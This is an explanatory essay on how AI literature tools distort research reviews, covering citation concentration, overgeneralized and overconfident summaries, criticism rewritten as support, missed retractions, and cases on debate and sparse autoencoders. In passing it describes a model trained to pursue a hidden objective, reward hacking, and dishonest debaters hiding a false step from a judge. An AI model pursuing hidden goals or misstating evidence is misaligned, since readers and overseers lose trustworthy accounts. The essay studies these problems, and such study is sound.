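The field data conflict with the experiments on citing from memory, but not with the experiments that used lists of real papers. The list experiments were about concentration, which Kusumegi and colleagues didn't measure.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models, without search, to write replacements that cited real papers. The papers the models chose were older than those originally cited and typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. They were also more often by people outside the original authors' network of co-authors, so a researcher who accepted them would read beyond her own circle, though perhaps the same well-known people as everyone else.

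One explanation is that researchers in the field used search. Models can't recall papers newer than their training data, but Bing Chat could search the web, and its users opened newer papers. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a system that wrote its own queries and then followed citation links also had about ten times the recall of an ordinary keyword search. Such systems may still favor highly cited papers, because more links lead to them. If the explanation is right, references should become newer among researchers who use AI to search, and older and more famous among those who rely on a model's memory. To test this, researchers would need to know which kind of tool each author used, and they can't learn that from an abstract.

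Authors may also have removed most of what the models suggested, or never asked for references. If an author replaced one reference in twenty with a paper from a model's memory, the typical citation count of her references would rise by 1% to 8%, based on the ratios that Liu and colleagues found. Kusumegi and colleagues found a fall of 2.34%. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different fields and models, but it suggests that authors either took very few references from models' memory or made other changes that more than offset the rise.

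If editing matters, careless authors should cite more like the models do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which shares several authors with the *Science* study. They checked 111 million references and examined papers citing works that don't seem to exist, a sign that nobody had checked a model's suggestions. The real references in these papers leaned more towards productive, highly cited authors than the references in papers from the same month and subfield with equally long reference lists.

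Inexperience could also explain that. Senior authors on papers with invented references had published much less than their peers (62% less on arXiv), and newcomers may cite big names with or without AI. A better test would be to save the model's suggestions and compare them with the published reference list.

It is also possible that each author broadened her reading, but everyone added the same papers. If so, AI users' new references should overlap with each other more than non-users' do, and the papers they added should gain citations unusually fast. In the example above, the ten recent papers would go from 50 citations to 150, so they would soon no longer look obscure. Kusumegi and colleagues could check this with the 101.6 million citations they already have by counting the distinct papers in equal-sized samples of references from users and non-users.

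The field data end in June 2024, before deep research tools arrived, and Kusumegi and colleagues expect later tools to have much larger effects, possibly in the opposite direction. Newer models may narrow citations more. Of the eleven models Alemohammad and colleagues tested, the four lightest and oldest concentrated their citations least. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references began to rise most steeply in mid-2024, and suggest that people had started letting AI search tools supply their citations. But the age of the model can't explain all of the narrowing, because GPT-4 already favored famous papers when it cited from memory.

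Repeating the study with data from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the effect has changed, but it would be harder. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve", a well-known sign of ChatGPT's style, peaked in 2024 and then declined sharply. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's writing would count many recent users as non-users.

### Deep research tools in use

No published study seems to have tracked which papers researchers cite after using a deep research report. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa examined what Asta cites, but not what its users do with those citations. The closest field data are in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), which analyzes Asta users' queries and clicks on papers.

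Some of those users steer the tool closely. One pasted in a section of a draft and asked Asta to add papers from three named software engineering journals and conferences, so if the resulting list was narrow, the user was at least partly responsible. Researchers could also use Ai2's records of Asta's citations to test whether papers that appear in many reports later gain more citations than similar papers that don't.

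An experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would randomly assign researchers to write a short review with a model that has no search, with a deep research tool, or without AI, and give several people in each group the same question. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of search, and comparing the tools' suggestions with the final reference lists would show how much people edit. The overlap between a group's lists on the same question would show whether its members converged on the same sources. For alignment, the questions should include some whose best answers are in forum posts.

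## Summarizing papers: how claims and criticism change

A summary can mislead even if every paper it cites exists and is relevant. It may make a finding sound more general by leaving out which systems the researchers tested, drop hedges such as "may" or "suggests", or give one small experiment as much weight as a dozen large ones. It may also leave out people who disagree, or report a paper's main result but not the result the reader needed.

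### One result on debate, shortened twice

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues published an experiment in which language models debated the answers to questions about stories that the models could read but the judges could not. Human judges picked the correct answer out of two 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

The summaries in this table are invented examples and don't come from any AI tool. Each leaves out one more qualifier than the one above it.

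| Left out | Summary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | People who could not read a story answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after two language models that could read it had debated the answer, compared with 60% without a debate. |
| Who could read the story | People answered questions about a story correctly 88% of the time after two language models had debated the answer, compared with 60% without a debate. |
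| Who could read the story, and what the questions were about | People answered questions correctly 88% of the time after two language models had debated the answer, compared with 60% without a debate. |

Every number in the last summary is right, but it makes a general claim about debate. The 60% is what people score when they haven't seen the story and are close to guessing, though a reader will probably take it as what people score on their own. People who could read the story would presumably do much better without any debate. The summary also seems to cover questions where the debaters know nothing that the judge doesn't, such as whether a proof is valid.

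Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in the same year, with weaker language models as judges. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. These results agree with the full summary of Khan's experiment and add a limit to it, but they look like a failed replication to someone who has read only the shortest summary.

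A tool can easily drop these qualifiers. The abstract of Khan's paper explains in one sentence who had the information and gives the result in a later one, so a tool that extracts short quotations, as Asta does, may pick up only the result. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that whether readers can recover what a summary removes matters more than how much it removes. Here readers could recover the qualifiers from the abstract, but only if they suspected something was missing. If later reviews cite the short version instead of the paper, the general claim gains authority without further experimental evidence.

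### How often AI summaries broaden a conclusion

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025, with ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the newest. The original texts were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*.

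They called a conclusion generalized if it had at least one of these features:

- It describes a whole category without saying how many or which members, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It uses the present tense for a result, where the past tense would refer only to the people studied.
- It recommends an action.

One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and it called the drug safe although the trial's stated conclusion did not mention safety.

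The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves had one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion overall, and every model here except Claude did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but didn't test this. They tried only one wording, "do not introduce any inaccuracies", so a more specific instruction might work better.

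For the full articles, they also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles'. In the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries. Such conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, though. If 20% of the expert summaries had one, for example, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21, which would mean that 55% of the AI summaries had one, 2.7 times the experts' share.

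Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study treats every departure from the original wording as an error, without separating exaggeration from reasonable inference. He also thinks it partly measures a difference in genre, because summaries are normally less restrained than abstracts. The objection has some force. In one published example, a summary of a finding about coffee and heartbeats changed "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase", which would mislead few readers. The headline rates combine such cases with ones like the dulaglutide summary. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they didn't check whether the broader claims were justified.

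Changes of tense matter more in alignment research than in a study of coffee. Changing "GPT-4 did this in our tests" to "language models do this" extends a finding about one model, which companies have since replaced several times, to all its successors.

### Whether newer models do better

The closest evidence on 2026 models concerns how certain a claim sounds. A claim's certainty can change without its scope changing, so this evidence can't show directly whether overgeneralization has become rarer. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as a newspaper report. They then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to compare the certainty of each new sentence with that of the original.

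They tested larger models on the newspaper task and on paraphrasing sentences from radiology reports, where size made no consistent difference. The table gives the percentage of findings in the newspaper task whose certainty changed, for a smaller model and a larger or newer one from each company.

| Model | Changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 23% | 21% |
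| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Opus 4.7 inflated certainty less often than the smaller Claude model, while the two Gemini models did so about equally often. GPT-5.4 made findings sound less certain twice as often as it made them sound more certain, which would make an established result look doubtful.

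Newspaper style encourages strong wording, but it doesn't explain all the changes in certainty. By the same measure, journalists' own news stories about these findings changed the certainty in only 24% of cases. Five models, most of them smaller, changed it in 38% to 64% of cases when they simply paraphrased. Many of these changes are probably slight, since people who compared sentences for Belem and colleagues often disagreed about which was more certain. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual's were.

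Belem and colleagues also gave the five models 500 whole abstracts to summarize, paraphrase or simplify. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and made claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as less certain. These results are provisional because nobody has checked this version of the measure thoroughly against human judgments. If they hold, the errors in a long review won't cancel out. Haiku 4.5 made 21% of claims more certain and about 2% less certain. At those rates, a review with one claim from each of 25 papers would overstate about five claims, and only about one in two such reviews would understate one.

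When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty, the share of newspaper versions with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The explicit instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, so it is worth adding to a request for a review, though many sentences still changed.

Advice is less clear on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalized conclusion at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at temperature 0. The two teams tested different models and measured different kinds of error, so both findings could be right. Most chat assistants don't let users change the temperature.

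A broader comparison also favors human writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank human summaries against those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, without knowing who had written which. The human summary ranked higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of text. It also scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. But the GPT and Claude summaries were slightly more coherent, so a reader who judges a review by how well it reads may not notice that it is less informative or less faithful. The test covered books, news, laws and other texts as well as science, and it didn't measure overgeneralization separately.

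### Results and caveats that go missing

Strong models now make few outright errors when asked specific questions about one paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test on research into microbes and cancer in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers without inventing or distorting anything. But 67 of GPT-5's answers and 68 of Gemini's left out something that experts had mentioned.

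An omission isn't always a fault, and the experts also left out things that the models included, in 62 and 51 answers respectively. But the models tended to omit the same information as each other, so asking a second assistant would recover less than one might hope, much as mixing models did little to diversify citations.

A caveat can also disappear before a model begins to write, if the tool has only the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B to score how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, including one on electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion. The exceptions were the humanities and social sciences journals.

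Thelwall used one model and one publisher, and he didn't test whether summaries of abstracts are more confident than summaries of full papers. He also didn't compare the model's scores with human ones, because he wanted to know how a model would read the text. The result is a reason to be cautious with tools like Asta, which can search only the abstracts of most papers. Even when such a tool has the full text, it may not retrieve the passage with the caveat.

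### Criticism that turns into support

A review also has to describe how papers relate to each other, including which ones dispute which. *Citing Less Critically*, by Liu and colleagues, found that models cite older and more famous papers than human authors do. It also compared the purposes of citing sentences written by models and by humans. Liu and colleagues removed 63,944 citing sentences from 2025 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models saw the sentences before and after each gap, the paper's title, the section heading and the number of works cited.

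Gemini 3 Flash labeled every human and replacement sentence as supporting, contrasting with or merely mentioning the cited work. A sentence counted as contrasting if it expressed disagreement with the cited work or presented it as a rival method that the citing paper improved on, so not every contrasting sentence was a criticism.

Contrasting sentences made up 19% of what human authors wrote and between 10.7% and 17.2% of what the models wrote. Five of the six models wrote more supporting sentences than the human authors, up to 41% compared with 21%. When a model replaced a contrasting human sentence, its version was also contrasting in 34.6% to 50.6% of cases and supporting in 12.5% to 31.1%. Supporting sentences became contrasting in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases.

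One of the removed sentences concerned theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. It cited work showing that language models fail to use this reasoning when they make decisions. GPT-5.1 filled the gap with a sentence saying that recent work shows such abilities can emerge in language models, and cited a different paper. Both papers exist, so checking that the references exist would not reveal that a favorable claim had replaced a criticism.

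The models never saw the removed sentences and had to guess what belonged in the gap, so these percentages don't measure how often a model loses criticism that it has read. People would also guess wrong sometimes, and Liu and colleagues didn't test how often. However, a writer who is unsure should write more neutral sentences and fewer supporting or contrasting ones. Most of the models wrote more supporting sentences instead, so the tilt towards agreement is probably real.

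The labels are imperfect too. Gemini agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 73% of 90 sentences, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.60, where 1 is perfect). The annotators also labeled GPT-5.1's replacements for 77 of these sentences. By their majority vote, contrasting sentences fell from 26% of the originals to 18% of the replacements, and supporting ones rose from 37% to 55%. The drop in contrasting sentences is only about six sentences, but Gemini's labels also show a drop.

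Giving GPT-5.1 more context made little difference. On a sample of 600 passages, 10% to 11% of its sentences were contrasting, whether it saw one sentence on each side, the whole paragraph, or the paragraph and the abstract. With live web search the share was still about 10%, compared with a third of the original sentences in this sample. This suggests that retrieval alone won't restore the criticism, but the result is for only one model. Several of the study's other five models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were already old when it came out.

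The choice of papers also depended on the purpose of the citation. The papers that human authors cited for contrast were their most recent and least cited, averaging 2.25 years old and 322 citations, compared with 2.93 years and 583 citations for papers cited as support. For contrasting citations, the models chose papers 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the human authors did, a larger age gap than for any other purpose. Training cutoffs don't fully explain this, since the pattern remained among papers from before 2024. The gap in citation counts was largest for supporting citations and much smaller for contrasting ones, for which two of the models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did.

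If alignment reviews follow the same pattern, the newest objections are the most likely to be missing from them. A reader who checks a sample of a review's claims against their sources should therefore include some papers the review cites as support.

### Combining papers that disagree

Al Kalbani and colleagues found that AI tools overstated how much the articles on the Spanish plume agree. A stricter test of how well models combine papers is possible in medicine, where experts write systematic reviews. For each review, they search for all the studies on a question by a fixed method and weigh them together. Researchers can give a model the same studies and compare its conclusion with the experts'.

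In 2023, Chantal Shaib and colleagues had GPT-3 summarize medical trials. Medically trained readers found that it summarized single trials faithfully but had trouble combining the findings of several. In 2024, Jay DeYoung and colleagues tested how well models up to GPT-4 synthesized medical trials and film reviews. When they varied the order of the documents and the proportion of favorable ones, the syntheses changed too much with the order, which shouldn't matter, and too little with the proportion.

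Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to how often current tools fail. A reader can still use the method to check an AI review by giving the tool the same papers in reverse order. If the conclusion changes, it didn't depend on the evidence alone. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the 2026 models they tested still made more factual errors than human writers, particularly in claims that required reasoning or synthesis.

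Even a perfect count of the papers for and against a claim would not be enough. Positive results are easier to publish, so the papers on a question tend to be more favorable than the experiments behind them. Scientists who pool studies learn to correct for this bias. *Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that language models may not correct for it, but its experiments did not test this. In alignment research, where some negative results appear only as forum posts, a tool that retrieves only papers would have the same bias.

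Research on debate shows why conflicting results are hard to summarize well. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for two opposing answers did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Khan and colleagues later found a large benefit from debate. An AI review could cite only the later paper, or it could call the results mixed, which is true but doesn't help someone decide whether to work on debate.

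A better review would point out that people wrote the arguments in the earlier study and didn't reply to each other, whereas in the later one language models argued over several rounds. Either difference could explain the results, and so could others, such as how much of the text the judges could see. Kenton and colleagues' experiment gives firmer evidence on the effect of the judges' access to the text, because they used the same debate method on questions where the judge lacked the text and on others where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

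## Judging whether an alignment idea is established, neglected or refuted

A careful summary can explain why experiments on debate gave different results. Calling debate established, neglected or refuted is a broader claim, because it also covers work that the tool never found. The tool has to infer the label from signals such as how often papers cite an idea, how few results a search returns, or whether a later paper reports a failure, and each of these can also appear when the label is wrong.

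### Established: many citations, few tests

An idea looks established when many papers state it, cite each other for it and don't dispute it, even if all the evidence for it comes from one laboratory. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, documented such a case in research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibers and damages them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this belief and recorded whether each of the 675 citations they gave for it supported the claim.

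He then compared ten papers that reported experimental data on the claim. Four supported it, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands of fibers. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, or about 50 each, compared with about two each for the other six.

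The claim spread in large part through reviews. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the citation chains that supported it, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random. Some authors also misreported the papers they cited. One of the six critical papers had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. The idea that amyloid builds up before other damage began as a hypothesis, but later papers stated it as fact and cited the hypothesis as proof. Nine of the 37 citations given for this idea were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

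Greenberg studied a single claim and did not test whether it was true. Sorting citations also takes judgment, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. His study shows that citations can build up this way, but not how often they do. Others have since found similar patterns. According to *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, 51 studies on removing tumors that have spread to the lungs mostly cited supporters of the operation, while an article that questioned it received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about food and water back through chains of citations and counts the chains that end in a document that doesn't make the claim or gives no source for it. Researchers may have picked these cases because they already had doubts, so the cases can't show how common the problem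 is.

An AI tool searching the myositis literature would probably retrieve many statements of the claim but few of the results against it. To judge how much weight to give those statements, a reader needs to know how many independent tests they are based on.

Suppose an experiment gives a positive result 75% of the time if a claim is true and 25% of the time if it is false. One positive result favors the claim by 3 to 1. Three independent positive results favor it by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, because the odds multiply. If three papers only restate the same result, the odds remain 3 to 1.

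Experiments can also be partly dependent. Suppose three groups use the same dataset, which has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes every experiment come out positive. The chance of three positive results is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75³ = 48% if the claim is true, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25³ = 11% if it is false. The table shows how far each kind of evidence should move someone who initially gave the claim a 50% chance of being true.

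| Evidence | Odds in favor | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent experiments | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Three experiments with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| One experiment reported in three papers | 3 to 1 | 75% |

Even a small chance that experiments share a flaw removes most of the benefit of repeating them. This matters in alignment research because different groups often test the same few open models on the same datasets and use the same language model to grade the answers.

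A reviewer can justify the label "established" by tracing each citation back to an experiment and grouping the experiments by team, model and dataset. The reviewer should then count the groups rather than the papers, and name at least one serious attempt to disprove the claim. If every citation leads back to the same experiment, the reviewer should say that one team has reported the result.

### Neglected: what an empty search can show

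A tool may call an idea neglected because it found few papers, because those papers have few citations, or because their authors wrote that the topic was underexplored. Such remarks are weak evidence, since they usually appear in papers that go on to study the topic. Authors also have a reason to exaggerate how neglected a topic is, because journals and conferences favor new work.

How much an empty search proves depends on its recall. Suppose the student thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has published exactly one test of cross-examination. If her tool's chance of finding such a paper is *r*, then after an empty search the probability that the paper exists is

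(1 − *r*)/(2 − *r*)

With a recall of 90%, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. But without a library login, the tools in the Spanish plume test had a recall of only 7% to 41%. At 41%, the probability falls to 37%. At 7%, it falls only to 48%, so the student has learned almost nothing.

Searching with more tools helps only if they miss different papers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has already tested an idea. If she searches with three independent tools, each with a recall of 41%, and finds nothing, the probability falls to 17%. But if any such test would be in a forum post, and none of the tools indexes that forum, the probability stays at 50% however many searches she runs.

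The work may also exist under another name. Alignment researchers use both "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" to describe what happens when a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. A search for one term can miss papers that use only the other.

It is harder to tell when researchers have tried an idea and abandoned it for good reasons. Greenberg noticed that researchers who published critical myositis papers hardly ever cited their own negative results again, perhaps because they had nothing more to say about them. An idea that three groups have tried and dropped may therefore appear in three papers with few citations, just like a promising idea that few people have noticed.

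A review that calls an idea neglected should name the places it searched, the terms it used and the date. It should also search for failures, for example by adding "negative results" or "does not work" to the idea's name. The reader should ask someone who has worked on the topic. The review still has to argue that the idea deserves more work.

### Refuted: failures that later papers don't mention

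A failed replication, in which repeating an experiment doesn't give the original result, is one of the clearest signs that a claim may be false. But an AI tool can easily miss it, because most later papers that cite the original don't mention the failure.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate in psychology, economics and the general journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had an average of 153 more citations than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations to nonreplicable papers made after the replication projects came out acknowledged the failure. The rest did not necessarily endorse the finding, since an author may cite a paper only for its method. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower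 standards to results they find interesting, but could not test this.

In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) studied how later authors cited four psychology findings that had failed in replications with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the originals. They read 604 articles that cited the original studies and judged whether each cited them favorably.

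One of the findings was facial feedback, the idea that moving the face into a smile makes people feel more amused. Favorable citations of the original study fell from 88% to 78% after the replication, and unfavorable ones rose from none to 7%. Another was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves less of it for the next task. Favorable citations of the best-known study went from 79% to 77%.

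The replication of ego depletion used a computer version of the task from a later, much less famous study. More than 88% of the articles that cited this later study also cited the replication, compared with about 20% of those that cited the famous one. Few articles cited the later study, but the difference suggests that a correction can reach people who follow a particular method and still miss most of those who cite the general idea.

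Researchers can reasonably keep citing a finding after a failed replication, because the replication may itself be flawed. Hardwicke and colleagues therefore checked whether the citing articles defended the original finding. Of the 60 articles that cited both the original study and its replication and still favored the original, 31 gave a counterargument, usually that the two experiments differed in some important way, and 29 gave none.

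Studies disagree about whether failed replications reduce citations. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* reports little sign of change after 95 replications in psychology. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covers 228 failed replications and estimates an average decline of 14%, which grew over time. A slow decline of this size would be hard to detect in a few years of data, so both results could be right. After a 14% decline, a paper with 100 citations a year would still get 86, so the decline would barely affect the output of an AI tool that relied on citation counts.

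### Whether AI tools notice retractions

A retraction should be easier to spot than a failed replication, because the journal publishes a notice. Journals retract papers for many reasons, including plagiarism, so a retraction doesn't always mean the finding is false. A review should still mention the retraction.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave the small model GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known papers that journals had retracted or corrected, or that critics had questioned. They asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive. The model had no search tool, so it had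 no access to information about the most recent retractions. Some of the claims may also be true despite the retraction.

AI tools that search can look up a paper's current status, but they don't do so reliably. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, May 2026) tested the free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers, 13 of them medical. The researchers asked each tool five questions per paper, requesting an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asking whether the journal had retracted it and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. The other general assistants did so for between 4 and 7. The three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper, and they included between 6 and 8 of the retracted papers in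 their overviews without a warning.

The overview scores may overstate how well the tools detect retractions. A tool passed if it left the retracted paper out for any reason, so one that found few papers could score well without detecting any retractions. The tests took place between June and September 2025, and developers have updated many of the tools since, so the results may be out of date.

One correct warning about a retracted paper is little evidence that a tool will notice the next retraction. In June 2025 *MIT Technology Review* asked four research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers (the AI Incident Database has reposted the results). Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2's ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5, all without mentioning the retractions. But Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* describes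 a test in which ScholarQA, now part of Asta, did flag a retracted paper on mentoring. Consensus has since started to use retraction data, which may have improved its results.

These tests matter less for alignment than for medicine, because much alignment work was never published in a journal that could retract it. People who find a mistake in their forum post may add a correction at the top, change the text or explain the mistake in a comment, and those who find one in their preprint can upload a new version or withdraw the paper. A tool with an old copy will miss all of these changes, and a database of retractions won't list most of them.

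### Sparse autoencoders: one negative result and a whole approach

A review can also make the opposite mistake of treating a method's failure in one use as a failure of the whole method. Suppose a method beats simpler ones on 30% of the tasks researchers care about. A test on one of those tasks, picked at random, would have a 70% chance of being negative, even though the method is worth having. A negative result is strong evidence about the tested task but weaker evidence about different tasks.

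Sparse autoencoders are a good example. These small networks represent a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept a person can recognize. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that features from a tiny language model were much easier to interpret than its individual neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

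These studies support the claim that sparse autoencoders find features that people can interpret and that affect what a model does. But they do not show that the method works better than simpler tools on practical tasks.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of that in the March 2025 update on the Alignment Forum. Lewis Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the training data. They compared classifiers based on sparse autoencoder features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probes worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of requests, where the feature-based classifiers did worse. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders but said it did not consider them useless.

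Other groups published similar results as preprints. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent gain over simpler methods. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, coauthored that paper, so its result is not fully independent of DeepMind's. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford compared ways to steer a model towards a concept and found that asking for it in the prompt worked better than sparse autoencoders.

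The best-known reply came in June 2025, when Kenny Peng and colleagues pointed out that the negative results mostly concerned concepts researchers already knew and wanted to detect or control. They argued that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. In an earlier experiment that fits this view, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded using sparse autoencoders among other tools, so their success doesn't prove that the autoencoders were necessary.

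Google DeepMind also kept working on the method. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models. That month Smith and Nanda, who co-wrote the negative update, published a paper with Nick Jiang and others on using sparse autoencoders to explore large collections of text.

The dispute continued in 2026, when Anton Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values. The random versions scored nearly as well on common tests, including one of how interpretable the features are. High scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

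The table shows how a review's conclusion might change if one group of documents were missing.

| Missing documents | Probable label |
|---|---|
| The negative results from 2025 and 2026 | Established |
| The replies and later uses | Refuted |
| Only the 2026 comparison with random versions | Refuted for detecting known concepts, established for discovering new ones |

Across all the documents, the evidence against the method is strongest for detecting and steering known concepts, where simpler methods have done better in several tests. Its value for discovering unknown concepts is contested.

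### Debate: an objection and a conditional reply

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping it would work in practice. They also proved that, with the best possible play on both sides, a judge who can check only simple steps could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes extremely long. The theorem assumes that the honest debater can always find the best move, which real systems can't do.

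Barnes's 2020 post on obfuscated arguments explains why this assumption matters. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument with exactly one false step. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step is false. If the judge has time to check only one step, and the honest debater has to guess which, the chance of exposing the error is 1%. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument.

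In June 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different set of rules, called prover-estimator debate. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. One debater, the prover, divides the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The other debater, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
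4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

The estimator no longer has to find the false step. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of being true, assuming the steps are independent. The prover can win only by showing that an estimate is wrong, which is hard for a dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is.

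The main limitation is that an honest prover with a correct argument of 100 steps could also end up with 37%, if neither side can tell that the steps are certain. The proof therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions hardly change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change a little. If an honest prover can find a stable argument, it can win without using much more computation than the other side. It is not yet known whether such arguments exist for the difficult questions that debate is meant to answer. The paper is mathematical and doesn't test the rules on language models.

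The objection is in a forum post, while the reply is in a preprint, with an explanation on the Alignment Forum. A review that included only the 2018 paper and Khan's experiment might call debate established, since it would have both a theorem and a positive result. A review that included the 2020 post but not the 2025 preprint might call debate refuted in theory. The preprint describes the objection, so a tool that found the preprint would have both, but if it only skimmed the text, it could report from the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, that the problem is solved.

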